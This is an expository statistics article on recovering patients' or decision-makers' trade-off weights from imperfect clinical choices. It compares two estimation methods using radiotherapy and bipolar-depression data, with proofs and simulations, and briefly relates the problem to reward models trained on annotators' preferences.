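# Recovering trade-off weights from imperfect choices: when "better than random" is enough, and what follows for reward models

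## The problem: inferring what someone values from choices that are often wrong

Preference inference means trying to work out what people value from their choices. Economists study it as revealed preference, and computer scientists study a version called inverse reinforcement learning. It becomes much harder when people make mistakes, because an odd choice can then reflect either unusual values or an error.

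A doctor who treats liver tumours with radiation has to set a dose for each patient. A higher dose lowers the risk that the tumour grows back but raises the risk of damage to the healthy part of the liver, so the doctor weighs one risk against the other. Later, an observer sees records of each patient's characteristics, the dose, whether the tumour returned and whether the liver deteriorated, but not the doctor's reasons. The observer wants to infer how much tumour control the doctor was willing to give up to spare the liver.

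Wang and Wang (2024), in *Adaptive Weight Learning for Multiple Outcome Optimization with Continuous Treatment*, asked this about 80 patients with 121 tumours between them. In such a case the patient is the principal, the person whose interests the decision should serve, and the doctor is the decision-maker. There are two outcomes. Let Y be 1 if the liver escapes toxicity and 0 if it does not, and let Z be 1 if the tumour stays under control and 0 if it does not, so that higher is better for both. The value of a dose for a given patient is then a weighted score,

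w·Y + (1 − w)·Z,

with the expected values of Y and Z under that dose filled in. The trade-off weight w lies between 0 and 1, and here it is the weight on avoiding toxicity.

The radiation data are unusual in that the estimate can be checked against a known answer. In the clinic's table of values, a patient with neither liver toxicity nor tumour regrowth scored 100%, one with both scored 0%, one with only regrowth scored 60%, and one with only toxicity scored 40%. These values correspond to w = 0.6. From the records, Wang and Wang estimated 0.55, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.525 to 0.586. The estimate is close, though the interval narrowly excludes 0.6.

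Using a single weight w assumes that tumour control is worth the same with or without toxicity. *Utility based approach in individualized optimal dose selection using machine learning methods* (Li, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) covers the same kind of liver treatment but uses numbers that clinicians gave directly for each of the four combinations of outcomes. If the two middle numbers add up to 100%, as 60 and 40 do, a weighted sum describes the clinicians' values exactly. If they do not, the value of tumour control depends on whether toxicity also occurs, and no single w can capture that.

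Asking people for their trade-off weights is simpler than inferring them, when it works. In *Estimation and Optimization of Composite Outcomes*, Luckett, Laber and colleagues (2021) use doctors' decisions instead, because patients find it hard to state such weights without a carefully designed questionnaire and an expert's numbers may miss differences between patients.

### Identification and estimation

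Suppose for now that the doctor never errs, and that there are only two doses. For a patient of type A, the higher dose lowers the chance of a spared liver from 0.90 to 0.75 and raises the chance of tumour control from 0.60 to 0.85. The difference between two options in the expected value of an outcome is a contrast. Write ΔY and ΔZ for the two contrasts, higher dose minus lower, so that here ΔY = −0.15 and ΔZ = +0.25. The higher dose has the better score whenever

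w·ΔY + (1 − w)·ΔZ > 0,

which for type A works out as 0.25 − 0.40w > 0, or w below 0.625.

A doctor with w = 0.3 gives type A patients the higher dose, and so does a doctor with w = 0.6. The second doctor cares twice as much about the liver, yet their records look the same no matter how many type A patients they treat.

The two doctors would choose differently for another type of patient. For type B, for example, the higher dose lowers liver safety by 0.20 and raises tumour control by 0.20, so it is the better choice only if w is below 0.5. If a faultless doctor gives type A the higher dose and type B the lower one, w must lie between 0.5 and 0.625.

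This is a problem of identification, which is separate from the problem of having too little data. *A general theory of identification* (Basse and Bojinov, 2020) says that identification concerns "what" can be learned and statistical inference concerns "how" to learn it. A weight is identified if different weights always imply different probability distributions for the observable data, so that unlimited data would determine it uniquely. In 1949, the economist Tjalling Koopmans separated the two problems by asking what an observer who knew the exact distribution still could not determine. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) calls a quantity partially identified when the data and assumptions confine it to a set that is smaller than the full range of possibilities but larger than a point. The interval from 0.5 to 0.625 is such a set.

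Even when choices identify a weight in principle, estimates of it can be poor if there is too little data. Luckett and colleagues simulated doctors who picked the better of two treatments 60% of the time, with a true weight of 0.25. With 100 patients, the estimates averaged 0.34 with a standard deviation of 0.24 across 500 simulated datasets, which is close to useless. With 500 patients, they averaged 0.25 with a standard deviation of 0.08. More data solved the problem here, which it can't do when the weight isn't identified. In other settings, collecting enough data may be impractical. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) describes choices among lotteries that identify the chooser's utilities in principle but largely fail to determine them at realistic sample sizes.

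### Between perfect choice and no assumption at all

Decision-makers err, and studies have measured how often they contradict themselves. Litvinova, Kurvers and colleagues (2022), in *How experts' own inconsistency relates to their confidence and between-expert disagreement*, analysed data on 102 radiologists who read the same mammograms twice, three to nine months apart. The typical radiologist changed the diagnosis in 21% of cases. Since the images were the same, one of the two readings had to be wrong in each of those cases. Surgeons are also inconsistent about whether to operate. A review by Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues (2025), *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making*, describes a study with 19 surgical test cases. On 17 of the cases, at least 10% of the surgeons reversed themselves, and on one, more than 40% did. People are inconsistent outside medicine too. *Convergence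 to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024) found that only 26% of experimental subjects behaved as perfect utility maximisers across all 75 of their decisions.

If we assume the doctor never makes mistakes, there may be no weight that fits the doctor's choices. Suppose the doctor gives the higher dose to 70% of type A patients and 40% of type B patients. A faultless doctor with a fixed weight would give different doses to patients of the same type only if that weight made the two doses exactly equally good. This requires w = 0.625 for type A and w = 0.5 for type B, so no single weight can explain both splits.

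Assuming nothing about errors fails in a different way, because the records then fit any weight. Suppose the doctor chose the higher dose for type A 70% of the time. The doctor was usually right if w is 0.3, which makes the higher dose best, and usually wrong if w is 0.7, which makes the lower dose best. Any other weight also fits the records, given some pattern of mistakes. Laidlaw and Russell (2021) make the general point in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* that suboptimal behaviour under one set of preferences is hard to tell apart from optimal behaviour under another. So the observer needs some assumption about competence, meaning the probability that the decision-maker picks the option that is best under the true weights. Manski's "law of decreasing credibility" holds that stronger assumptions make the conclusion less believable, which is a reason to look for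 the weakest assumption that works.

"Better than random" looks like that assumption. If the doctor is right more than half the time with each type of patient, the more common choice for each type is the best one. The 70% share for type A then puts w below 0.625, and the 40% share for type B puts it above 0.5. The observer has recovered from imperfect choices the same interval that a faultless doctor would have revealed.

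The phrase "with each type of patient" matters because the radiologists did better than chance on average, but on some mammograms most of them gave the wrong diagnosis. An observer who assumed the majority was right would draw the wrong conclusion from those cases, however large the sample.

Authors also use different baselines for a minimally competent doctor. Luckett and colleagues use a coin toss. *Trust Me, I'm a Doctor?* (2026) assumes that no doctor's judgment does worse on average than giving every patient the control treatment, and calls this assumption "charitable". Wang and Wang take "better than random" to mean that a single number in a formula is positive.

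### The logistic choice model

That formula is the logistic choice model, also called Boltzmann or softmax choice. It makes the probability of choosing an option proportional to

exp(β × value of the option).

β is the choice precision. At β = 0 the decision-maker ignores value and picks at random, and as β grows the probability of picking the best option approaches 1. With two options, the chance of picking the better one depends only on β times the gap in value between them, so mistakes are rarer when the gap is larger.

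For a type A patient, the higher dose leads by 0.13 if w = 0.3 and by 0.01 if w = 0.6. The model then predicts these shares of type A patients on the higher dose:

| β | w = 0.3 | w = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 79% | 52% |
| 28.8 | 98% | 57% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 73% |

The third value of β is the one that Wang and Wang estimated from the radiation records, where value also runs from 0 to 1. (β has no meaning apart from such a scale: with scores in percentage points, the same behaviour would give a β of 0.288.)

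Two faultless doctors with these weights would be indistinguishable on type A, but two logistic doctors with β = 28.8 are easy to tell apart, because they make mistakes more often when the decision is closer. This advantage depends on the logistic formula being right and on knowing β. An observer who sees a 57% share and does not know β could explain it equally well with w = 0.6 and β = 28.8 or with w = 0.3 and β of about 2.2. To tell which explanation is right, the observer needs to see choices for patients with other contrasts.

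The radiologists provide some evidence that mistakes cluster where the options are close in value, since they were more likely to reverse themselves on images that divided their colleagues. But that finding concerns how hard an image is to read, and a decision about a hard image can still matter a great deal.

### What the other dose would have done

All of these calculations treated the contrasts as known. In practice, the observer has to estimate them from the same records, and each patient received only one dose. To infer what would have happened under the other dose, both Luckett and colleagues and Wang and Wang make three standard causal assumptions.

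Consistency means that a patient's recorded result is the one that the recorded dose would have produced in that patient. It fails if, for instance, one recorded dose covers two different ways of delivering the radiation.

Positivity means that every kind of patient has some chance of receiving each dose. Without it, the records contain no comparison to learn from. A faultless doctor would tend to violate positivity by giving the same dose to all patients of the same kind, so some error or variation in practice helps the observer.

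The last assumption, no unmeasured confounding, requires that among patients who look alike in the records, the choice of dose is unrelated to how they would have fared under either dose. This can fail in liver radiotherapy, where doctors track liver function with the ALBI score, which is computed from albumin and bilirubin and is higher when function is worse. *Radiation dose is associated with improved local control* reports that among patients with tumours over 5 cm, those given lower doses had worse scores before treatment (an average of −1.97 against −2.39). *The role of ALBI score in patients treated with stereotactic body radiotherapy*, which pooled two trials, found that patients with worse scores had a higher risk of liver failure after radiation. If the records omitted the score, the lower dose would look more dangerous than it is because patients with weaker livers received it,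 and the higher dose would seem to do the liver little harm.

The error then distorts the observer's estimate of the weight. Suppose the observer believes that the higher dose reduces a type A patient's liver safety by 0.05, when the true reduction is 0.15. A well-informed doctor who usually gives such patients the lower dose will appear to have a w above 0.83, and so to be unusually afraid of toxicity, when any w above 0.625 would explain the choice.

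Luckett and colleagues acknowledge that no analysis of observational data can verify this assumption. It is also hard to reconcile with the assumption of competence, because good doctors are good partly because they notice things about a patient that are never recorded.

### From doctors to annotators

Developers of AI systems face a similar inference problem on a far larger scale. A reward model is a neural network that gives an answer a score, and developers train it to predict which of two answers people would prefer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual procedure. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers take a language model that has already learned from large amounts of text, replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number, and adjust the network until its scores make the annotators'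 choices as probable as possible. The probability that an annotator prefers the first answer is σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the two scores and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). This is the logistic choice model with two options and β set to 1. Comparisons alone cannot identify the absolute level of the scores, because adding the same constant to every score leaves the predictions unchanged. Developers then train a second language model to produce answers that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) credits the framework to Christiano and colleagues in 2017.

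An annotator who picks one answer over another may be weighing accuracy against brevity or caution, much as the doctor weighs tumour control against toxicity. The radiation records list the two outcomes separately, but a comparison record may contain only the prompt, the answers and the choice.

Luckett and colleagues describe their approach as relying "solely" on clinicians acting approximately in each patient's interest. Their theorems also require causal assumptions, a correctly specified score, patients who vary enough to distinguish one weight from another, and a particular model of how mistakes arise. Which of these conditions make it possible to recover the weights, and which still hold when the decision-maker is an annotator comparing two answers from a language model?

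## A model in which the best option is picked with a given probability

Luckett and colleagues assume that a doctor's competence can vary with the kind of patient but doesn't depend on how much better the best treatment is. The analyst estimates the competence and the trade-off weight together from the same records.

### From records to a weight

The method handles a choice between two treatments. For each patient, the records hold a list of characteristics x, the treatment A, and the outcomes Y and Z. The analyst works through four steps:

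1. Fit a regression for each outcome, which predicts it from the patient's characteristics and treatment. The regressions supply the expected outcomes under the treatment that the patient didn't receive, so this step needs the causal assumptions.
2. Take a candidate weight w, compute the weighted score of both treatments for every patient, and note which treatment scores higher. Call that treatment d_w(x).
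3. Model the probability that the doctor chose d_w(x) as expit(x'β), where expit is another name for the function σ used in reward models and x'β is a constant plus a weighted sum of the patient's characteristics. An ordinary logistic regression finds the best-fitting β.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a grid of weights from 0 to 1, and keep the weight that makes the recorded choices most probable.

In this model, β is a list of coefficients, not the choice precision of the logistic choice model. If all the coefficients are zero, the doctor has a 50% chance of being right about each patient.

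Step 4 maximises a product with one factor per patient. The factor is expit(x'β) if the doctor's choice matches d_w(x) and 1 − expit(x'β) if it doesn't. Luckett and colleagues call the product a pseudo-likelihood because it uses estimated regressions in place of the true expected outcomes. They search over a grid because a small change in w doesn't affect the product until it flips the recommended treatment for some patient, so an optimiser can't use the slope to decide which way to move w.

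The calculation is simpler if competence is the same for all patients. For each weight, the best-fitting competence is then just the match rate m, the share of patients who received the treatment that the weight recommends. The average log-likelihood is

m·log(m) + (1 − m)·log(1 − m),

which is lowest at m = 1/2 and rises equally on either side. The analyst therefore ends up with the weight whose match rate is furthest from 50%, and it makes no difference whether the rate is above or below.

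Patients may also differ in what they care about, so Luckett and colleagues let the weight vary with the patient's characteristics, as w(x) = expit(x'θ). A grid over every coefficient in θ would be too large, so they use a random walk, the Metropolis algorithm. At each step, they propose a θ close to the current one and refit β. They move to the new θ if the likelihood is higher, and otherwise move with a probability equal to the ratio of the new likelihood to the old. After the last step, they keep the θ that gave the highest likelihood.

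### Agreeing cases reveal competence

Suppose doctors are deciding whether to give an antidepressant to patients with bipolar disorder. The drug may relieve depression but can trigger mania. Let Y be relief from depression and Z be freedom from mania. For patients in group C, the drug makes both outcomes worse, so withholding it is right for any weight w. For patients in group D, it improves Y by 0.3 and worsens Z by 0.2, so giving it is right only if w is above 0.4.

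If doctors withhold the drug from 70% of group C, their competence with that group must be 0.7. If they also withhold it from 70% of group D, and their competence is the same there, then withholding is usually the right choice for group D and w is below 0.4. An observer who saw only group D could not conclude this, because a competence of 0.3 and a w above 0.4 would produce the same records.

Suppose the doctors give the drug to 70% of group C and still withhold it from 70% of group D. Their competence with group C is 0.3. If it is also 0.3 with group D, the drug is the better choice there and w is above 0.4. The observer can therefore learn the weight even from doctors who do worse than a coin toss, by treating the option they pick less often as the better one. To do this, the observer measures competence on patients for whom both outcomes favour the same treatment, then uses it to infer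 the weight from patients for whom the outcomes conflict.

### The identifiability theorem

In an earlier version of the paper, Luckett and colleagues took identification for granted. The 2021 version concedes that the model is not identifiable as it stands and adds a theorem with the conditions that make it so. Apart from some technical bounds, there are three:

- The true coefficients, β₀, are not all zero.
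- For any θ other than the true one, θ₀, the two resulting rules recommend different treatments for some patients and the same treatment for others.
- Among the patients for whom the rules agree, characteristics vary enough to determine β from those patients alone. The same holds among the patients for whom the rules disagree.

The proof takes a few lines. Suppose some other pair, θ and β, gives every choice the same probability as the true pair does.

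Where the two rules recommend the same treatment, the doctor picks it with probability expit(x'β) under one pair and expit(x'β₀) under the other. These probabilities are equal, so x'β = x'β₀. Since the patients vary enough, β = β₀.

Where the rules recommend different treatments, a choice that is right under one pair is wrong under the other. So expit(x'β) = 1 − expit(x'β₀) = expit(−x'β₀), and therefore β = −β₀.

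Both equations can hold only if β₀ = 0, which the first condition rules out. Under the second condition, both kinds of patient would exist for any wrong θ, so θ must equal θ₀.

The condition about varied characteristics links competence in one group to competence in the other. If x contained a marker for membership of group D, the doctors' competence with group D could be anything, whatever they did with group C, and the observer would again have two possible explanations.

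Real doctors may well do worse when the outcomes conflict, since those cases seem harder. Suppose w is above 0.4, the two groups are the same size, and doctors are right 70% of the time with group C but only 45% of the time with group D. The correct weight then matches 57.5% of choices, while a weight below 0.4 matches 62.5%. An analyst who assumes constant competence will therefore conclude that w is below 0.4, and data from more patients will make the analyst more confident in that wrong answer.

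### Right more than half the time, with every patient

Luckett and colleagues also give a simpler condition in Remark 6. It is enough for the doctor to be right more than half the time with every kind of patient, even if the doctor's accuracy varies from one kind to another.

The more common treatment for each kind of patient must then be the best one, as with the radiotherapy patients of types A and B. All weights that fit the records therefore lead to the same recommendation for each kind of patient.

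This argument identifies only the treatment rule and the doctor's competence, as does the published proof. Identifying the weight also requires that no two weights lead to the same rule, which the paper assumes separately. For types A and B, the choices narrowed w only to between 0.5 and 0.625. That is enough for treating further patients of those two types, but it may not be enough for a new treatment with different contrasts, where the best choice could depend on where in the interval w lies.

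### Simulations

In Luckett and colleagues' simulations, each patient had five characteristics, two of which determined how well each treatment worked. Their formulas imply that one treatment was better on both outcomes for about 37% of patients, so agreeing cases were common. The table shows the average estimate across 500 simulated datasets when the true weight was 0.25, with the standard deviation in brackets.

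| Patients | Competence 0.2 | Competence 0.4 | Competence 0.6 | Competence 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.25 (0.05) | 0.33 (0.24) | 0.34 (0.24) | 0.25 (0.05) |
| 200 | 0.25 (0.03) | 0.28 (0.16) | 0.28 (0.16) | 0.25 (0.02) |
| 300 | 0.25 (0.02) | 0.26 (0.12) | 0.26 (0.11) | 0.25 (0.02) |
| 500 | 0.25 (0.01) | 0.25 (0.08) | 0.25 (0.08) | 0.25 (0.01) |

Competence matters more than sample size over this range. One hundred decisions by doctors who are right 80% of the time give a better estimate than 500 decisions by doctors who are right 60% of the time. Doctors who are right only 20% of the time are as informative as those who are right 80% of the time, as the match-rate argument predicts.

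In another simulation, competence rose with one patient characteristic, as expit(0.5 + X₁). It was below one half for about 16% of patients, so the condition in Remark 6 fails. The theorem's conditions are still enough here, and with 500 patients the estimates again averaged 0.25, with a standard deviation of 0.03.

The paper also measures how well patients would fare if doctors followed the estimated rule. With 500 patients and a competence of 0.6, the rule achieved an average score of 1.88, against 1.90 for the best possible rule and 0.38 for the simulated doctors. With 100 patients it achieved 1.70, slightly less than the 1.76 from maximising Z alone, although the paper says that the method improves on maximising either outcome alone. An analyst who didn't know the weight might have maximised Y instead and scored only 0.38.

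Weights that vary between patients are much harder to recover. With 500 patients, the estimated θ was on average 0.60 away from the true θ, which has a length of only 1.12. The resulting rule still picked the best treatment for 95% of patients. Many different weights lead to nearly the same decisions, so good decisions are weak evidence that the weights were estimated well.

The paper's tests of what happens when the analyst uses the wrong formula for the weights also measure the quality of the decisions, not the accuracy of the weights. The wrong formula left out one relevant characteristic and the square of another. When the omitted terms had small effects, the average score with 500 patients was 1.76 instead of 1.77. When the effects were large, it was 1.73 instead of 1.88, though still far above the doctors' 0.67. With only 100 patients, the wrong formula had scored no worse than the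 correct one, so more data helped the correct formula much more.

### Antidepressants in bipolar disorder

The paper's real example comes from STEP-BD, an American study of bipolar disorder that enrolled 4,360 patients at 22 sites between 2001 and 2007. All of them entered a standard care pathway, in which doctors and patients decided on treatment together, and some later joined randomised trials (Wu, Laber and colleagues, 2015, *Who will benefit from antidepressants in the acute treatment of bipolar depression?*).

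Luckett and colleagues estimated weights from the standard care records, because random assignments don't reflect anyone's judgment. They used the randomised data to help choose which patient characteristics to include. The decision was whether to prescribe any of ten antidepressants. In the main analysis, the outcomes were a depression score and a mania score. In a second analysis, they replaced the mania score with the average severity of eight side effects. They ran each analysis three times, with different assumptions about what could vary between patients. Where a quantity was allowed to vary, the table gives its average.

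| Second outcome | What varies between patients | Weight on depression | Competence | Gain over standard care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mania | Nothing | 0.039 | 0.431 | 1.8% |
| Mania | Competence | 0.039 | 0.440 | 3.9% |
| Mania | Competence and weight | 0.334 | 0.448 | 8.3% |
| Side effects | Nothing | 0.601 | 0.462 | 5.2% |
| Side effects | Competence | 0.100 | 0.472 | 5.7% |
| Side effects | Competence and weight | 0.378 | 0.487 | 6.1% |

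The estimated weights are hard to believe. In the side-effect analysis, the weight on depression falls from 0.601 to 0.100 when the only change is to let competence vary. In the mania analysis, a weight of 0.039 on depression makes one point of mania as bad as about 25 points of depression. According to Wu and colleagues, the depression scale only runs from 0 to 22, so if the analysis used the raw scores, a one-point worsening of mania would outweigh the most severe possible depression score. In the earlier version of the paper, which used only age and substance abuse as patient characteristics in this analysis, the same weight was 0.115.

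One reason may be that the data contain few conflicts between the outcomes. Among patients with a history of substance abuse, those on antidepressants had worse depression and apparently worse mania. Among the other patients, those on antidepressants had less depression and about the same mania. A rule that gives antidepressants only to people without such a history, which the authors call sensible, would therefore look right at almost any weight. The full analysis used more characteristics and may have found some conflicts, but we can learn very little about w from these two groups alone.

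All six competence estimates are below one half. Taken literally, they imply that the doctors would have served their patients better by tossing a coin. The theorem allows this, but Remark 6 doesn't. It is also hard to reconcile with the paper's premise that doctors are trying to do what is best for each patient, and the paper doesn't comment on it. When nothing varies between patients, the estimated competence is 0.431. This is also the match rate furthest from 50% that any weight produces, so no weight could have matched more than 56.9% of the doctors' choices.

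Unmeasured confounding could produce this pattern. If doctors prescribed antidepressants to patients who were getting worse in ways the records didn't capture, the drugs would look harmful and the doctors would look mistaken. The analysis adjusted for earlier depression and mania scores, which should reduce the problem but can't rule it out.

The gains over standard care don't show whether the weights are right, because a rule that improves both outcomes beats standard care whatever the weight is. In both analyses, every estimated rule improved both outcomes. In the simplest version of the main analysis, for instance, the average depression score fell from 2.480 to 2.336 and the average mania score from 0.868 to 0.857.

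A formal test rejected the idea that all patients had the same weight (p < 0.001). But the data don't show which patients cared more about depression, because every coefficient reported in the main analysis was within 1.4 standard errors of zero.

### Near ties

The model also has an odd feature that would remain even with perfect data. A doctor with a competence of 0.8 picks the better treatment 80% of the time, however much better it is. For type A radiotherapy patients, the two doses are equally good at w = 0.625. At w = 0, the higher dose is better by 0.25, and 80% of patients get it. At w = 0.62, it is better by only 0.002, and 80% still get it. At w = 0.63, the lower dose is better by 0.002, and the share on the higher dose drops to 20%.

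Wang and Wang object that two doses with the same overall score should be equally likely choices. They also point out that the model ignores useful information, because it considers which treatment is better but not by how much.

The objection matters because most of the information about the weight comes from near ties. A slightly wrong weight gives the wrong recommendation only for patients whose two treatments are almost equally good. Luckett and colleagues note that the behaviour of their estimates depends largely on these patients, so the method relies most on the cases where its model of the doctor is least realistic.

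Accuracy that varies with the difficulty of the case need not bias the estimate. Suppose doctors are right 95% of the time in clear cases and 51% of the time in near ties, but the analyst assumes the same accuracy in every case. A wrong weight will still tend to match fewer of the doctors' choices, because for each kind of patient where it favors the wrong treatment, doctors choose the other one more than half the time. In a large enough sample, the true weight therefore matches the most choices. But the near ties carry far less information than the model assumes, so the estimate will be less precise than its standard error suggests.

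## A model in which costly mistakes are rarer

Wang and Wang replace the fixed competence with one that depends on how much is at stake. In their model, the chance that a doctor gives dose a to a patient with characteristics x is proportional to

exp(β × [w·Q_Y(x, a) + (1 − w)·Q_Z(x, a)]),

where Q_Y and Q_Z are the expected outcomes at that dose. This is the logistic choice model applied to the weighted score, and β is again the choice precision.

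The jump at a tie disappears. With β = 28.8 and w = 0, the higher dose scores 0.25 more than the lower dose for type A radiotherapy patients, and 99.9% of them get it. At w = 0.62 the two doses are nearly tied and 51% get the higher one, and at w = 0.63, 49% do. For any patient, the doctor picks the better of two doses 81% of the time if their scores differ by 0.05, and 95% if they differ by 0.10.

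"Better than random" here means that β is greater than 0, so a better dose always has a higher chance of being chosen than a worse one. The model is more restrictive than that, because the formula also fixes exactly how fast mistakes become rarer as the gap in score grows.

Unlike Luckett and colleagues' method, the model can handle a dose on a continuous scale. The patient's characteristics affect the choice only through the expected outcomes and, if the weight varies between patients, through the weight.

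### Fitting the model

The algorithm has four steps:

1. Fit a regression for each outcome on the patient's characteristics and dose, which gives an expected outcome at every possible dose.
2. Find the w and β that make the recorded doses most probable.
3. Use the estimated w to compute the weighted score of each dose for each patient.
4. Recommend the dose with the highest score.

Step 2 maximises another pseudo-likelihood, a product with one factor per patient. Each factor is exp(β × score) for the dose the patient received, divided by the integral of exp(β × score) over all the doses the patient could have received. (With a short list of doses, a sum replaces the integral.)

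A small change in w now changes every factor slightly, so an optimiser can follow the slope to the maximum without a grid search. The weight can again vary between patients, as w(x) = expit(x'θ).

The analyst has to choose the range of doses to integrate over. If it includes very poor doses that no doctor would consider, the doctors will look more discerning than they are, and the estimate of β will be too high.

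### Recovering the weight from two coefficients

Take any two doses and divide the probability of one by the probability of the other. The integrals cancel, and taking logarithms leaves

log-odds = βw·ΔY + β(1 − w)·ΔZ.

This is a logistic regression with two predictors, the contrasts ΔY and ΔZ, and no intercept. The coefficients are βw and β(1 − w). Their sum is β, and the first coefficient divided by the sum is w.

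Suppose β = 2 and w = 0.7, so the coefficients are 1.4 and 0.6. The doctor picks the better of two options with probability σ(1.4) = 0.80 if they differ only by one unit of Y, and with probability σ(0.6) = 0.65 if they differ only by one unit of Z. An observer who sees these two rates can convert them back to log-odds of 1.4 and 0.6, add them to get β = 2.0, and divide to get w = 1.4 / 2.0 = 0.7.

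Neither of these choices involves a trade-off, because the right answer is the same for any w strictly between 0 and 1. The observer learns the weight only because the doctor makes fewer mistakes about Y than about Z. In Luckett and colleagues' method, such cases give information about the doctor's competence but not about the weight. The extra information is reliable only if the formula is correct. If the doctor makes more mistakes about Z because Z is harder to predict, the observer will wrongly conclude that the doctor cares less about it.

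A third kind of choice tests the formula. If one option gains a unit of Y and loses a unit of Z, the log-odds should be 1.4 − 0.6 = 0.8, so the doctor should choose it 69% of the time. If the actual rate is 50%, the formula is wrong.

In the first section's example, the formula also narrows the estimate of w from an interval, 0.5 to 0.625, to a single number. The shares on the higher dose, 70% for type A and 40% for type B, have log-odds of 0.85 and −0.41. Solving the two equations gives coefficients of about 13.5 and 11.5, so β is about 25 and w is about 0.54. The records are the same, so all the added precision comes from the formula.

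The value of w also depends on the units of the outcomes. If the analyst recorded liver safety in percentage points but left tumour control on a scale from 0 to 1, its coefficient would be 100 times smaller and w would fall to about 0.01, even though the decisions were the same.

### When the outcomes move together

The regression can't separate the two coefficients if ΔY and ΔZ are always in the same proportion. Suppose there are three doses, and each step up lowers liver safety by 0.05 and raises tumour control by 0.10. Then ΔY = −0.5·ΔZ for every pair of doses, and the log-odds become β(1 − 1.5w)·ΔZ. The observer can learn only the product β(1 − 1.5w). This product is 2.5 for a doctor with β = 10 and w = 0.5, and also for a doctor with β = 5 and w = 1/3, so the two doctors have the same choice probabilities.

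Wang and Wang's Assumption 7 rules this out. It has two parts:

- For some patients, the covariance matrix of the two expected outcomes across doses has full rank. In other words, both outcomes change with the dose, and neither is an exact linear function of the other.
- Among those patients, characteristics vary enough to determine θ.

The first part can never hold with only two doses, because any two points lie on a line. The observer must then rely on differences between patients, as with types A and B.

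To prove that the weight is identified, suppose that some pair β and w gives every dose the same probability as the true pair, β₀ and w₀. The log-odds between any two doses must then agree, so

[β₀w₀ − βw]·Q_Y + [β₀(1 − w₀) − β(1 − w)]·Q_Z

has the same value at every dose. If either bracket were not zero, one outcome would be constant across doses or the two would lie on a line. Assumption 7 excludes both possibilities for some patients, so for them both brackets are zero. Adding the brackets gives β = β₀, and since β₀ is not zero, w = w₀. If the weight varies between patients, this argument gives w(x) for each such patient, and the second part of the assumption then gives θ.

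The proof requires β₀ to be nonzero but doesn't depend on its sign. If doctors consistently favoured worse doses, both coefficients would be negative, but their ratio would still be w, so we could recover their patients' weight from those choices too. As in Luckett and colleagues' theorem, identification requires choices to depend on the outcomes in a known way, but the choices don't have to be good.

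### Simulations

Wang and Wang simulated patients with two characteristics, X₁ and X₂, and a continuous dose A. The average outcomes were

Y = A(4X₁ − 2X₂ + 2) − 2A² and Z = A(2X₁ − 4X₂ − 2) − 2A².

For a patient with X₁ = X₂ = 0, the best dose for Y is 0.5 and the best dose for Z is −0.5, on an arbitrary scale. The true weight on Y was 0.3, so the best dose overall is −0.2. Each row of the table summarizes 500 simulated datasets, with standard deviations in brackets. The last column gives the average score of the recommended doses, which could be at most 0.64.

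| Patients | β | Estimated w | Datasets where a test rejected β = 0 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.15 | 0.322 (0.275) | 50% | 0.48 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.286 (0.189) | 88% | 0.56 |
| 250 | 0.15 | 0.303 (0.200) | 88% | 0.56 |
| 250 | 0.25 | 0.294 (0.130) | 99.8% | 0.60 |
| 500 | 0.15 | 0.300 (0.143) | 99.6% | 0.60 |
| 500 | 0.25 | 0.300 (0.089) | 100% | 0.62 |

The error in w shrinks roughly as 1/β, because w appears in the formula only multiplied by β. When β is small, even a large change in w barely affects the choices. With 500 patients, raising β from 0.15 to 0.25 cut the standard deviation by 38%, close to the 40% that the 1/β rule predicts. Since the error also shrinks as 1/√n, doubling β helps about as much as quadrupling the number of patients.

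Wang and Wang write that their method consistently beats maximising a single outcome, even in small samples. But with 100 patients and β = 0.15, it scored 0.48 against 0.47 for maximising Z alone, and its results varied much more between datasets. The simulated doctors scored −0.39, so an observer can learn something about the weight even from doctors who make poor decisions.

Patient-specific weights again require more data. The true coefficients on X₁ and X₂ were −2 and 2. With 500 patients and β = 0.4, the estimates had standard deviations of about 1.05, even after Wang and Wang removed three datasets with extreme estimates. With 1,000 patients and β = 0.6, the standard deviations were about 0.4.

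In all these simulations, the doctors followed the formula exactly and the analyst used the correct form of regression for the outcomes. The results therefore show how precise the method is when its assumptions hold, but they don't test the assumptions.

### The radiation study

The 80 liver patients received their radiation in five or six sessions. Wang and Wang counted a patient as having toxicity if their ALBI score had risen by more than 0.5 six months after treatment, or three months after if the six-month score was missing. They predicted toxicity from the average dose to the liver, and regrowth of any of a patient's tumours from the dose to the tumours. The share of the dose that reached the liver differed between patients, so the same prescription carried different risks. This variation helps to separate the two coefficients.

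The estimated β was 28.8, with a 95% confidence interval from 20.5 to 37.0, so the data clearly reject random dosing.

Wang and Wang call the estimated toxicity weight of 0.55 "pretty close" to the clinicians' stated 0.60, but the interval, 0.525 to 0.586, excludes 0.60. Its width implies a standard error of about 0.016, so the stated weight is about three standard errors from the estimate. Avoiding toxicity is worth 1.5 times as much as avoiding regrowth in the clinic's table, but only 1.2 times as much under the estimate. The doctors may have departed from the table, the model may be wrong, or the interval may be too narrow.

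Wang and Wang also let the weight depend on the patient. They estimated a weight on toxicity of 0.51 for patients with tumours of 5 cm or more and 0.65 for patients with smaller ones. They find this plausible because tumour control should matter more to sicker patients. The evidence is hard to judge because the reported p-value for the difference is 0.07, yet the two confidence intervals, 0.47 to 0.54 and 0.58 to 0.71, don't overlap, which would normally imply a p-value below 0.01. The number of tumours and the initial ALBI score made little difference to the weight.

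### What else the formula assumes

The method needs accurate outcome regressions, and errors in them could explain the gap between 0.55 and 0.60. Suppose the true weight is 0.60 but the regression overstates the effect of dose on toxicity by 20%. The toxicity coefficient will then be too small by a factor of 1.2. The analyst will find a ratio of 0.5 to 0.4 instead of 0.6 to 0.4, which gives a weight of 0.56. Only about 15% of the patients, roughly a dozen people, had toxicity, so the regression is unlikely to have estimated the effect of dose to within 20%.

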